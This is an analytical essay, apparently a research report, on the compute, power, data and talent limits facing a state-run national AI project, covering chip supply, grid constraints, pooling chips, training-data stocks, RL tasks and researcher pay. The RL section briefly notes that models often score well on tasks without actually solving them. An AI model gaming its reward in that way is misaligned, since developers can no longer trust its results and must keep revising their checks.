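Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI's supply chain analysis. The project could take logic wafers from phone and computer makers. But nearly all CoWoS capacity and HBM already goes into AI chips, so a priority order for either would mostly take chips from other AI companies.

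More packaging and memory therefore have to come from new production lines. Dean cites reports that makers of both expanded production about 2.5-fold between 2023 and 2024, and that TSMC then planned to grow 1.6-fold a year. If a state paid them to repeat the 2024 expansion for two years, output would reach 6.25 times its starting level, compared with 2.6 times at the planned rate. The project's country could then have about 2.4 times as many chips as it would otherwise, if it got all the extra ones. But AI's share of today's wafers would have to rise from 12% to about 75%, so logic production would probably limit output before the two years ended.

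That may already be happening. Epoch AI called logic a softer limit in 2024 and 2025 because AI companies could outbid other buyers, and Dean thought wafer supply was very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028. But by March 2026, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis reported shortages of memory and of wafers from N3, one of TSMC's most advanced processes. They also found rental prices rising even for Nvidia chips almost two generations old.

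Expanding wafer production takes longer than expanding packaging. To make more wafers, an existing plant needs new lithography machines, which print the circuits. These come mostly from the Dutch company ASML and take 12 to 18 months to deliver. Epoch AI allows about two years in total for installation and for the plant to reach a good yield. A new plant takes about three years to build, judging by TSMC's in Arizona, plus time for permits. Federal environmental reviews averaged about 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018. A determined government could cut most of the review time, since it imposes the requirement itself, but it could not make ASML assemble machines faster.

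American law also has limited reach here. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all AI chips, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains, and the largest maker of HBM, SK Hynix, is South Korean. Washington can order Nvidia to supply a national project before its other customers, and can give orders to Micron, an American memory maker. It cannot use the Defense Production Act to command TSMC, SK Hynix or ASML, but it can already influence who gets their output. Exporters who want to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China must show that this will not reduce the capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

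A government may get more chip plants built by guaranteeing to buy their output than by ordering companies to build them. Aschenbrenner thought the main obstacle to more plants might be that TSMC would not try, since it expected AI demand to grow by "only" about 50% a year. A company that builds a $20 billion plant bears the loss if the boom ends. A purchase guarantee would give TSMC less reason to hold back, though the first extra wafers would still be years away. Berg and Ho acknowledged that a war over Taiwan, one of the most likely reasons for starting a national project, could cut off the supply altogether.

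### Turbines, transformers and the grid

Analysts disagree about whether electricity limits American AI. Fortune (2025) cited a Deloitte industry survey that found grid stress was the main limit on new data centres. Epoch AI researchers argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. These views can be reconciled, because the grid is slow to provide more power, but a company spending tens of billions on chips can afford to generate its own.

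Many companies are turning to on-site power generation for their data centres. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect that by 2028 more than half of the data-centre capacity added each year will rely on it. This avoids the wait for a grid connection, but companies must then wait for generating equipment.

Gas turbines are the best-known shortage. Kaufman (2025) reported that GE Vernova, the leading American maker, had roughly a decade of orders. The Power Bill, a small publication whose figures need some caution, reports that GE Vernova's large turbines are sold out into 2029 or 2030, with about 100 GW under contract and new orders taking about three years. If the company delivers 100 GW over three or four years, 18.5 GW is seven to nine months of its output.

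Priority orders would probably help most here. GE Vernova is American, so the government could put its own project ahead of the utilities and other data centres that have already ordered turbines. But priority orders would not add turbine factories. Manufacturers have reason to be wary of building them, because forecasts of electricity demand have been badly wrong before. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020 (Lovins, 2025). Data centres used 4.4% in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. As with chip plants, a guaranteed purchase could persuade manufacturers to expand. Fuel is unlikely to be the problem. Aschenbrenner calculated that even a 100 GW cluster would need only about 1,200 new gas wells, which 40 drilling rigs could prepare in less than a year.

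A power plant also needs transformers, which change the voltage, and often new transmission lines. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* describes the shortage of all this equipment as severe and unlikely to end within the next few years, even if deregulation goes perfectly. The government could claim the next transformers that factories finish, but that would leave fewer for utilities, which need them to repair and extend the grid.

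Connecting to the grid is slow mainly because of rules and studies, over which a government has more control. *The Grid Can't Wait and Neither Can America*, by the investment firm Stonepeak, gives a queue of 2,600 GW and a median wait of nearly five years. Most of that queue consists of wind, solar and battery projects waiting to sell power. Data centres waiting to buy it can also face delays, of up to seven years in Virginia according to Azhar. Anthropic blamed such delays on lengthy regulatory processes that vary from place to place. Federal and state governments could let one project skip the queue or waive its permits, but the project would still need power lines with enough capacity to supply it.

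Data centres may need fewer new power lines than the queue suggests. A Duke University study, described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*, found that about 100 GW of data centres could connect to existing grids without new power plants or upgrades if they cut their demand for short periods when the grid is under strain. A government could make this a rule for its own project at almost no cost. The 18.5 GW is less than a fifth of that total, but the 100 GW is spread across the country, so it would help a project with many sites much more than one with a single giant site.

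Berg and Ho also read the Defense Production Act as allowing the government to requisition electricity. They listed two plants near Homer City, a 1.9 GW plant 32 miles away and a 1.8 GW plant 86 miles away. With the 4.5 GW planned for the site, these would provide 8.2 GW. That is enough for their original figure but less than half of the corrected one, and the plants' current customers would have to find power elsewhere.

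### Pooling the chips that already exist

Consolidation avoids almost all of these lead times because the chips already have buildings and electricity. Berg and Ho's fourfold to fivefold gain assumes that the project would use the same share of its chips for its largest training run as a company does. Epoch AI's later estimates of who uses the world's chips allow a rough check:

| Chips in the pool at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Multiple of OpenAI's |
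|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI | 6.13 million | 3.5 |
| All AI chips in the United States | About 14.5 million | 8.3 |

The last row is my own rough product of two Epoch AI figures, so it is less certain.

By then, 20.2 million H100-equivalents had gone on sale worldwide, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the American share since 2022 at 72%. Berg and Ho's factor of four or five is between the factor from merging the five laboratories and the factor from taking every AI chip in the country, including those that run Google's search and Meta's advertising.

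The five laboratories' existing chips could together do about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, assuming the same utilisation and 8-bit numbers as Berg and Ho. That is more than 80 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Much of the gain would come from chips that now serve customers. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve its products, which have around a billion users. A state that redirected all of OpenAI's computing power to training would have to shut those products down or replace the capacity.

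The pool would also be awkward to use for a single training run. Google's laboratory trains on its own TPU chips and Anthropic uses many of Amazon's Trainium chips, while the other laboratories rely mainly on Nvidia chips, so engineers would have to adapt the software. The chips are also far apart. The five data centres with the most computing power hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times as many as Colossus 2, but they are in Tennessee, Texas, Indiana, Georgia and Oklahoma. Consolidation might take months rather than years.

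After this one-time gain, the project grows no faster than the supply of new chips. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5x in 2026, in line with new production, and the American share holds, the United States will end 2026 with about 36 million H100-equivalents. In 2025, Berg and Ho expected 27 million by the end of 2027, although they counted only Nvidia's chips. A state that began pooling chips now would need little of the extra money in their estimate, because private companies have already spent it.

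### China's shortage of chips

China has the opposite problem from the United States. It connected 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times the American figure, according to an analyst quoted by the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83% of that, but the 54 GW of new coal and gas plants could supply almost three times the power that 27 million efficient chips need.

China is short of the chips themselves. Since 2022 it has received about 10% of the world's AI computing power, including what it makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts for computing hardware and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Each H100-equivalent therefore needs about 2,100 watts and cost about $79,000, compared with 851 watts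 at Colossus 2 and about $50,000 at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. China can supply the extra electricity and can probably afford the extra cost, but neither gives Huawei more chips to install.

Memory is the tightest limit. Epoch AI's study of Huawei estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, which implies about 200 times Huawei's output. By 2028 the memory gap should narrow to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to nine times, leaving an output gap of about 100 times. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly found that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. More money would raise Huawei's output only as fast as China can make more memory and better logic chips, which is why China's secret project to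 build its own lithography machines matters.

Buying chips abroad would be quicker. Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled HBM in late 2024, before American export controls took effect, and in Epoch AI's data unexplained demand rose to about 38% of supply that quarter. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million would more than double the roughly two million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. A change in American export policy could therefore affect the size of a Chinese project more in one year than a large budget increase would.

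Beijing could also pool China's AI chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a hypothetical Chinese national project with 10% of the world's computing power, against 15–20% for the leading American one. At the end of 2025, all of China's chips together would have provided slightly more computing power than OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents, so a complete merger could briefly have given China the largest single AI project. The five American laboratories combined would still have had three times as much computing power as China. A Chinese pool would mix Nvidia chips with domestic ones, whose software Epoch AI describes as unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI's researchers expect that, for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them.

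## Data: whether a much larger training run could be fed

A state with enough chips for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would also need enough training data. Berg and Ho, who proposed a run of that size, focused on physical limits such as chips and power and did not test whether data would be a limit.

### How much text the run needs

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about 0.8 English words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token in a huge collection of text, and software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions.

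A bigger model and more text both use computing power, so developers have to decide how to divide it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that the two should grow in equal proportion. They then trained a model called Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters of the earlier Gopher and over four times the text, for the same compute. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task. The usual rule of thumb from this work is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives:

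training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens = 120 × parameters²

For 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the model should have √(2 × 10²⁹ ÷ 120), or about 41 trillion parameters, and 20 times as many tokens, or about 820 trillion. Training sets typically have between 0.2 and 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The amount of text grows only with the square root of compute, so smaller runs need less than one might expect:

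| Training run | FLOP | Tokens under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion |
| Five American laboratories' chips at the end of 2025, pooled for 100 days | 4 × 10²⁸ | 365 trillion |
| National project | 2 × 10²⁹ | 820 trillion |

This extrapolates the rule a long way, since the project's run would use about 350,000 times as much compute as Chinchilla's. One of the three methods Hoffmann and colleagues used suggests that the amount of training text should grow slightly faster than the model. Extending that result to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP gives about 2,400 trillion tokens.

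Developers can also choose a different ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 to 1 is best only for minimising training error on a fixed budget. Companies often use more text and a smaller model, because small models are cheaper to run. A state project with few users could instead train a larger model on less text.

### How much text exists

The most detailed estimate is in *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024). They started from about 250 billion pages in Google's index, 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they estimated that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They thought developers could use 10% to 40% of it without much loss of quality.

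Developers can also train on the same text more than once. In a 2024 article with the same title, Villalobos and colleagues adjusted for both quality and repetition and estimated an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The project would need 820 trillion tokens, which is 2.7 times the central estimate but within the range. The 300 trillion already includes the gain from repetition, so multiplying it by a further gain would count repetition twice.

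Recent estimates of the stock of text still differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts high-quality public text at only about 10 trillion tokens and says some training sets are already close to that. Villalobos and colleagues gave the same figure in 2022 but dropped it after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could outperform books and papers as training data. The gap between 10 trillion and 300 trillion therefore seems to come mostly from different definitions of high-quality text. According to Data Stewards, the AI Index, a survey of the field, repeats the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues that developers will use up the stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

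Under the 20-to-1 rule, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The project could use the rest of its computing power by training a model of about 110 trillion parameters on fewer than three tokens per parameter. GPT-3 and Gopher had between one and two. In a simple model by Villalobos and colleagues, this "undertraining" can bring gains equal to those from a 100-fold larger run with enough text before they level off. The extra chips would still improve the model, but by less than they would with enough text.

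### Repeating the text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to measure what repetition is worth. Up to four passes through the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, and the gains faded quickly after about 16. They fitted this formula:

effective tokens = unique tokens × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−repeats ÷ 15))]

However many times developers repeat the text, it is worth at most as much as 16 times that amount of new text. The first three rows below roughly cover the 10% to 40% of the indexed web that Villalobos and colleagues thought usable, and the last row uses the Safety Report's figure.

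| Unique usable tokens | Passes needed to match 820 trillion fresh tokens |
|---|---|
| 200 trillion | 4 to 5 |
| 100 trillion | About 11 |
| 50 trillion | Impossible (the limit is 800 trillion) |
| 10 trillion | Impossible (the limit is 160 trillion) |

With 100 trillion unique tokens, the model would have to process about 30% more text in total, so the project would need 30% more compute or a smaller model. Even this is probably optimistic, because the largest model in the experiments had about 9 billion parameters and the project's would have over 4,000 times as many. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that the penalty for having too little unique text grows with model size.

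Better training methods could help. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that training a model on the same text too many times makes it worse, because it memorises the text. They prevented this with a much stronger version of a standard technique that keeps parameters small, and then averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that, with unlimited compute, these methods were equivalent to having about five times as much text. That gain would more than cover the project's shortage, but their main experiments used 200 million tokens, about one four-millionth of what the project needs. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reports further gains from averaging models, also on a very small dataset.

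### Images, video and model-written text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that images on the web are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens and video to 1,350 trillion. Together these are twice what the project needs, but the conversion is crude because it counts every second of video as 30 tokens, regardless of its content. The Safety Report says that developers need new techniques to get useful training out of video. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that images and video would not prevent a data shortage.

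Models can write almost unlimited text, but this eases a data shortage only if training on it helps. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters, using web pages that a model had rewritten clearly or as questions and answers. Training on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than training on web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no better than web text, and model-written textbooks alone were worse.

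The speed-up probably overstates the benefit for a leading laboratory. Kang and colleagues compared the mixture with unfiltered web text. Rewriting cleans up bad pages, but laboratories already do that by filtering. The advantage of synthetic text also looked smaller for larger models. If the project trained on 820 trillion tokens of the same mixture, it would still need about 550 trillion tokens of human text.

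### Tasks that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning (RL) depends much less on human text. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful strategies more likely. RL works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding.

RL had become a major part of training by 2026, but it is hard to tell how much of the compute it used. Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026) reported that Scale AI, which supplies Google DeepMind and Meta, was working mostly on RL, but this describes only one supplier's business. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing blog post, claims that leading laboratories now use more compute after pretraining than during it. Its clearest example is a single coding model, Cursor's Composer 1.5.

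Small experiments suggest that pretraining will remain important. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, for a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pretraining always got the largest share, and the best RL share rose and then fell. Even if half of the project's compute went to RL, pretraining with the other half would need about 580 trillion tokens of text.

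Good tasks are expensive. Barber and Denain spoke to 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI and heard that most cost between $200 and $2,000 each. The model also needs an environment to work in, such as a copy of a website. SemiAnalysis says simple copies cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One person told Barber and Denain that a good copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000.

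A state could easily afford a million RL tasks at $2,000 each, since $2 billion is less than 1% of a year's spending at Apollo's share of GDP. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a task uses about $2,400 of computing over its life, based on 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens in each of five training runs. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it has an interest in making expensive ones look worthwhile. On its figures, a million tasks would use computing worth only about 1% of the project's yearly hardware budget. To keep its chips busy, the project would need tens of millions of tasks, or much longer ones.

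Expert time could run out before money does. If the full $2,000 per task paid for experts at $100 an hour, a million tasks would take 10,000 people a year. Barber and Denain heard that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Models often find ways to score well without solving the task, so developers must revise the scoring repeatedly. Models also learn nothing from tasks they always solve or never solve.

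RL may also be a very inefficient way to learn. A model can generate more than a million tokens on a long task and get only a pass-or-fail result, which carries at most one bit of information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that RL on such tasks yields about a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. But information about how to finish a week's work may be worth far more per bit than information about the next word on a web page. In a reply to related work by Ord, Epoch AI argued that the data on RL scaling is thin and that RL has probably become much more efficient.

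### What a state could add

Copyright exemptions would help with general ability, because books and journalism cover almost everything. But developers already train on copyrighted pages, and the estimate of 300 trillion tokens includes them, so an exemption would mainly remove legal risk and open up sites whose owners now block AI developers. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes this blocking as a growing problem. A project that obeyed the strictest reading of copyright law would be very short of text, since *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) collects 8 terabytes of openly licensed text, or only about 2 trillion tokens.

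Private posts and messages are the largest source that a state could seize. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. They doubted that any developer could use all of this text, because rival companies hold it and using it would gravely violate people's privacy. A government willing to ignore privacy could force the companies to hand it over. Much of it would be small talk, which might improve a model's grasp of everyday language but probably not its engineering. Villalobos and colleagues thought that all of this text would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half.

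Administrative records, such as tax and health files, are more useful for narrow applications. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* argues that health and laboratory data could support valuable specialised systems. A model trained on millions of patient records might predict disease well without getting better at writing software. Surveillance footage and location records have the same limitation.

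Classified archives are probably too small to matter for pretraining. A billion pages of 500 words each would be about 0.6 trillion tokens, less than a thousandth of what the project needs. The archives could still help with intelligence analysis or weapons design. Old forecasts with known outcomes could also be turned into RL tasks, which might improve the model's judgement more generally.

Experimental facilities could produce test results that the web lacks. The Safety Report lists scientific hypotheses among the things that developers struggle to check, and a laboratory can test some of them. Training on the results could make a model better at science, but experiments take time, and skill at one kind of task does not always carry over to others. One founder told Barber and Denain that training on mathematics transfers less well than training on other tasks.

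A state could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. At that rate, they would need more than nine years to write 820 trillion tokens.

### Whether data or compute binds first

In ordinary pretraining, the project would probably run out of good text before it ran out of computing power. A run using the five laboratories' pooled chips would need slightly more text than the central estimate of what exists, so almost all the chips the state bought after that would go into a run with too little text. Forecasters should therefore count a tenfold increase in compute as less than a tenfold gain.

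A crash programme would also run short of text sooner. If the largest training run grows 4x to 5x a year from Grok 4, released in July 2025, companies will need more than 300 trillion tokens in the first half of 2028. Villalobos and colleagues expected researchers to find substitutes as text became scarce, but a state that reached the shortage a year earlier would have that much less time to find them.

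The clearest sign of a binding data shortage would be laboratories spending more on data than on compute, as Villalobos and colleagues suggested. In 2026 they were spending far less on data. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on RL environments, while its compute spending reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Another sign would be a laboratory choosing not to start a much larger pretraining run when it has the chips for one. Grok 4 is still the largest run in Epoch AI's figures, which is consistent with laboratories making that choice, but they also need chips for RL and for serving customers, and many no longer publish the size of their runs.

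## Talent: researchers and skilled workers

A state that had bought the chips and gathered the text would still need people who know how to manage very large training runs. Few people have this skill, and teaching it to others takes years. When funding grows faster than the number of skilled people, much of the money can go to raising the pay of those who already have the skill.

### Why research money can go into pay

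Most research spending is salaries. If a government doubled the research budget and the number of researchers could not change, their pay would double and the amount of research would stay the same. In practice, higher pay attracts some newcomers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, s, which is the percentage rise in staff for each 1% rise in pay. For a budget that goes entirely on salaries:

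staff multiple = (spending multiple)^(s ÷ (1 + s))

If s is 0.5, doubling the budget raises pay by 59% and staff by only 26%. If s is 2, it raises pay by 26% and staff by 59%.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used wages reported in a large government survey to show that federal research spending significantly raised the pay of American scientists and engineers. The largest gains went to physicists and aeronautical engineers, who did much of the defence work. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) adds that the data ran from 1968 to 1994, and that civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, saw no such gain. This makes a general rise in engineers' pay a less likely explanation for the result.

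Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, a programme would get about 67% to 77% of the estimated research. He also argued that government funding raises researchers' wages, and that companies without it do less research of their own because they have to match those wages. A state AI project that hired from private laboratories would slow them down, and a forecaster has to subtract that loss from the project's gain.

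Later work is more favourable to government funding. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen studied 26 industries across the OECD countries over 23 years, and French firms from 1980 to 2015. To isolate the effect of government funding, they used changes in national defence budgets, which depend more on wars and elections than on conditions in any one industry. A 10% rise in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% rise in privately funded research in the same industry. One possible reason is that companies can also use government-funded laboratories and trained scientists for their own projects.

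The two findings are less opposed than they look, because an industry can expand by hiring engineers from other industries even if the country has no more of them. Spending also rises when firms pay the same people more, so spending alone does not measure how much extra research took place. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) found that increases in non-defence research funding since the Second World War raised innovation and business productivity in the long run. Universities have time to train more scientists over that period, but they would not during an AI project meant to finish in three years.

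### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion a year. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, studied the increase using budget, grant and staffing records. Adjusted for consumer prices, the budget rose by 76%, nearly twice the percentage increase of the previous decade. Adjusted for biomedical research prices, which had risen faster than consumer prices, it rose by 66%.

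The number of people grew much less. Postdocs, the junior scientists who do most of the laboratory work, increased by 18% in biology, and senior life-science faculty by 13%. Those counts include people whom the NIH did not fund, so they understate how fast its own workforce grew. But the grants themselves show a similar pattern, because their average size grew faster than their number:

| New applications for the main NIH research grant | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
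|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Grants awarded | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Average grant, not adjusted for inflation | $217,000 | $345,000 | $360,000 |

Larger grants can pay for equipment and extra staff as well as higher salaries. Freeman and Van Reenen did not estimate the effect on wages, but it may have been modest, because the gap between the two price measures implies that research costs rose only about 6% more than consumer prices over the five years. Immigration is one likely reason, since foreign-born scientists made up much of the increase in postdocs and about half of them had trained abroad.

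There is little clear evidence that doubling the NIH budget produced more science. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew steadily after 1999, with no obvious jump. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study of scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000, which found that winning made only a small difference to how much they published. However, most scientists believed that the doubling had helped. Paper counts do not measure quality, and nobody knows how much research there would have been without the money.

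Budget growth then slowed to 3% in 2004 and stopped by 2007, which left the budget about 11% below its 2004 level after adjusting for research inflation. The doubling had drawn in more scientists, who now competed for fewer grants. By 2007 the average winner of a new grant had submitted 2.1 applications, up from 1.7 in 2003, and so spent more time writing proposals.

Freeman and Van Reenen recommended slower, steadier growth, because setting up five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as setting up one. That is good advice for a health agency, but a crash programme accepts waste to save time. More serious concerns for a crash programme are the weak evidence of extra output and the risk that recruits will hesitate to change careers for a project that the next Congress could cut.

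### Returns to more researchers

Even when the money does buy more people, output usually rises more slowly than staff. The standard formula is:

research output = constant × researchers^λ

If λ (lambda), the exponent on the number of researchers, is 1, twice the researchers produce twice the output. If it is below 1, they produce less than twice as much because they get in one another's way or make the same discovery separately, which economists call "stepping on toes". With λ at 0.5, a laboratory that has ten times as many researchers produces about 3.2 times as much (10^0.5), so each researcher produces about a third as much as before.

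The value of λ is very uncertain. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates that run from about 0.1 to 0.85, which give very different answers for a large expansion:

| Researchers | Output if λ = 0.1 | Output if λ = 0.5 | Output if λ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 1.1x | 1.4x | 1.8x |
| 10 times as many | 1.3x | 3.2x | 7.1x |
| 100 times as many | 1.6x | 10x | 50x |

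Those estimates mostly come from patents and national research statistics, and none is for an AI laboratory. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, argue that better data might not settle the matter, because researchers often cannot tell which inputs produced a given advance. To explain progress in chess programs, for example, one could count the few people working on the best program or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software, but either count would miss the contribution of faster computers. In many datasets, Erdil and colleagues write, no measure of research effort predicts progress much better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0). They regard this as a weakness of the data, and they cite a review of many earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns.

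The pay effect and λ compound. With s and λ both at 0.5, doubling the salary budget adds 26% to staff but only 12% to output. That is equivalent to an exponent e of about 0.17 in the earlier formula for how much time extra money saves, lower than any value in that section's table. A project that spent its extra money only on researchers would therefore save very little time.

In the formula that Erdil and colleagues use, each improvement also makes the next one harder to find, so a team that started at 3.2 times the old pace would gradually slow down unless it kept growing.

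Merging rival laboratories could improve these returns without any hiring. Companies duplicate some work because they keep their results from one another. A single project could avoid having five teams repeat the same failed experiment, but it would lose some variety in research approaches.

### How few people can do the work

Estimates of the frontier workforce are rough, and most come from recruiters and journalists. tportal's *Ova industrija stvorila je tržište rada kakvo Silicijska dolina nije vidjela*, relaying Euronews, suggests that perhaps only a few hundred people in the world can build the most advanced systems. A Chinese headhunter quoted in Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* estimated that about 200 people in China alone could lead a large pretraining run. The two figures are hard to reconcile under one definition unless China has a very large share of these people.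 Either way, the people who can lead such work are a small fraction of the staff at the companies that employ them.

Researchers who have led large training runs are valuable largely for experience that nobody has written down, such as which data mixtures failed and how to rescue a run that is going wrong. Only a few companies have enough chips to give anyone that experience. *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports a recruiter's estimate that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy spending on pretraining. A state could therefore fund a thousand new doctorates and still gain very few people who have led a large run.

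Recent pay offers to AI researchers are consistent with a nearly fixed supply of them. In July 2025, Meta was reported to have offered leading researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. According to 宁明亮 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and an Anthropic co-founder both said the offers were real, while a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in Antena 3's *Cât câștigă, în medie, un angajat OpenAI. Sumele sunt uluitoare*. ChinaTechNews puts the top yearly packages in China in 2026 at 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million.

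Further down the market, AI salaries rose by 35% to 45% in two years, according to a recruiter quoted in TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars*. Another source in the article says that jobs that once took two or three months to fill now take four to six months or longer. Rising pay and slower hiring suggest a real shortage, though recruiters have some incentive to report one.

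A single company can still grow quickly by hiring from the others. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. That is about 2.7x per year, though the count includes sales and office staff. Meta, by contrast, hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, by one count that 宁明亮 cites.

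A state could afford to hire leading AI researchers. OpenAI's stock awards for 2025 total about $6 billion, or 2.5% of what the United States would spend in a year on a programme with Apollo's share of GDP. But paying more would mostly move researchers from one American laboratory to another. 宁明亮 argues that the highest offers reflect what a company would lose if a rival hired the researcher. If so, merging the laboratories would end much of the bidding, and the offers are a poor guide to how much each extra hire would speed up a national project.

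### Electricians, builders and chip engineers

The skilled workers who build data centres and chip plants are also in short supply, and AI researchers can't replace them. An American electrician usually spends four or five years as an apprentice. TSMC said in 2023 that a lack of skilled workers had delayed its first plant in Arizona, and it brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. xAI's four-month construction of Colossus shows that one project can find enough workers if it pays for them, but ten such projects at once would compete for the same electricians.

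Manual and technical work is easier to expand than research in that managers can divide it into narrower jobs and train people for them in months, as American aircraft factories did during the Second World War. Keeping the workers can be difficult, as the Manhattan Project's high turnover showed.

### What a state can do

Of the government's main tools, only visas can quickly add trained people to the national total. The NIH doubling shows how much difference immigration can make, and the bomb project also relied on immigrants. All three experts whom Ord credits with saving the plutonium bomb were immigrants. Visas also don't harm morale, since the recruits come by choice.

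Security clearances make it harder to recruit researchers. The United States normally grants them only to citizens, and Freeman and Van Reenen note that the National Security Agency and many defence laboratories and contractors hire only citizens for critical research. They also describe the security workforce of the time as weighted towards older staff. Strict clearance rules would exclude many foreign-born researchers from an AI project from the start and split up teams that had worked together for years. Checking the remaining researchers would take time. A government in a hurry could clear people provisionally, but this would raise the risk of admitting a spy. Recruitment is harder still if the project itself is secret.

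Secondment, in which a company lends its staff to the government, is probably the fastest way to get experienced people. They stay employed by the company and, if the agreement allows it, keep their stock, which few people would give up at current prices for a civil servant's salary. According to IBTimes UK's account of Anthropic's filing, its staff held options worth about $98 billion on paper in June 2026, about $48 billion of which they could not yet exercise. But companies have a strong incentive to lend their second-best researchers, unless the government takes over the whole laboratory.

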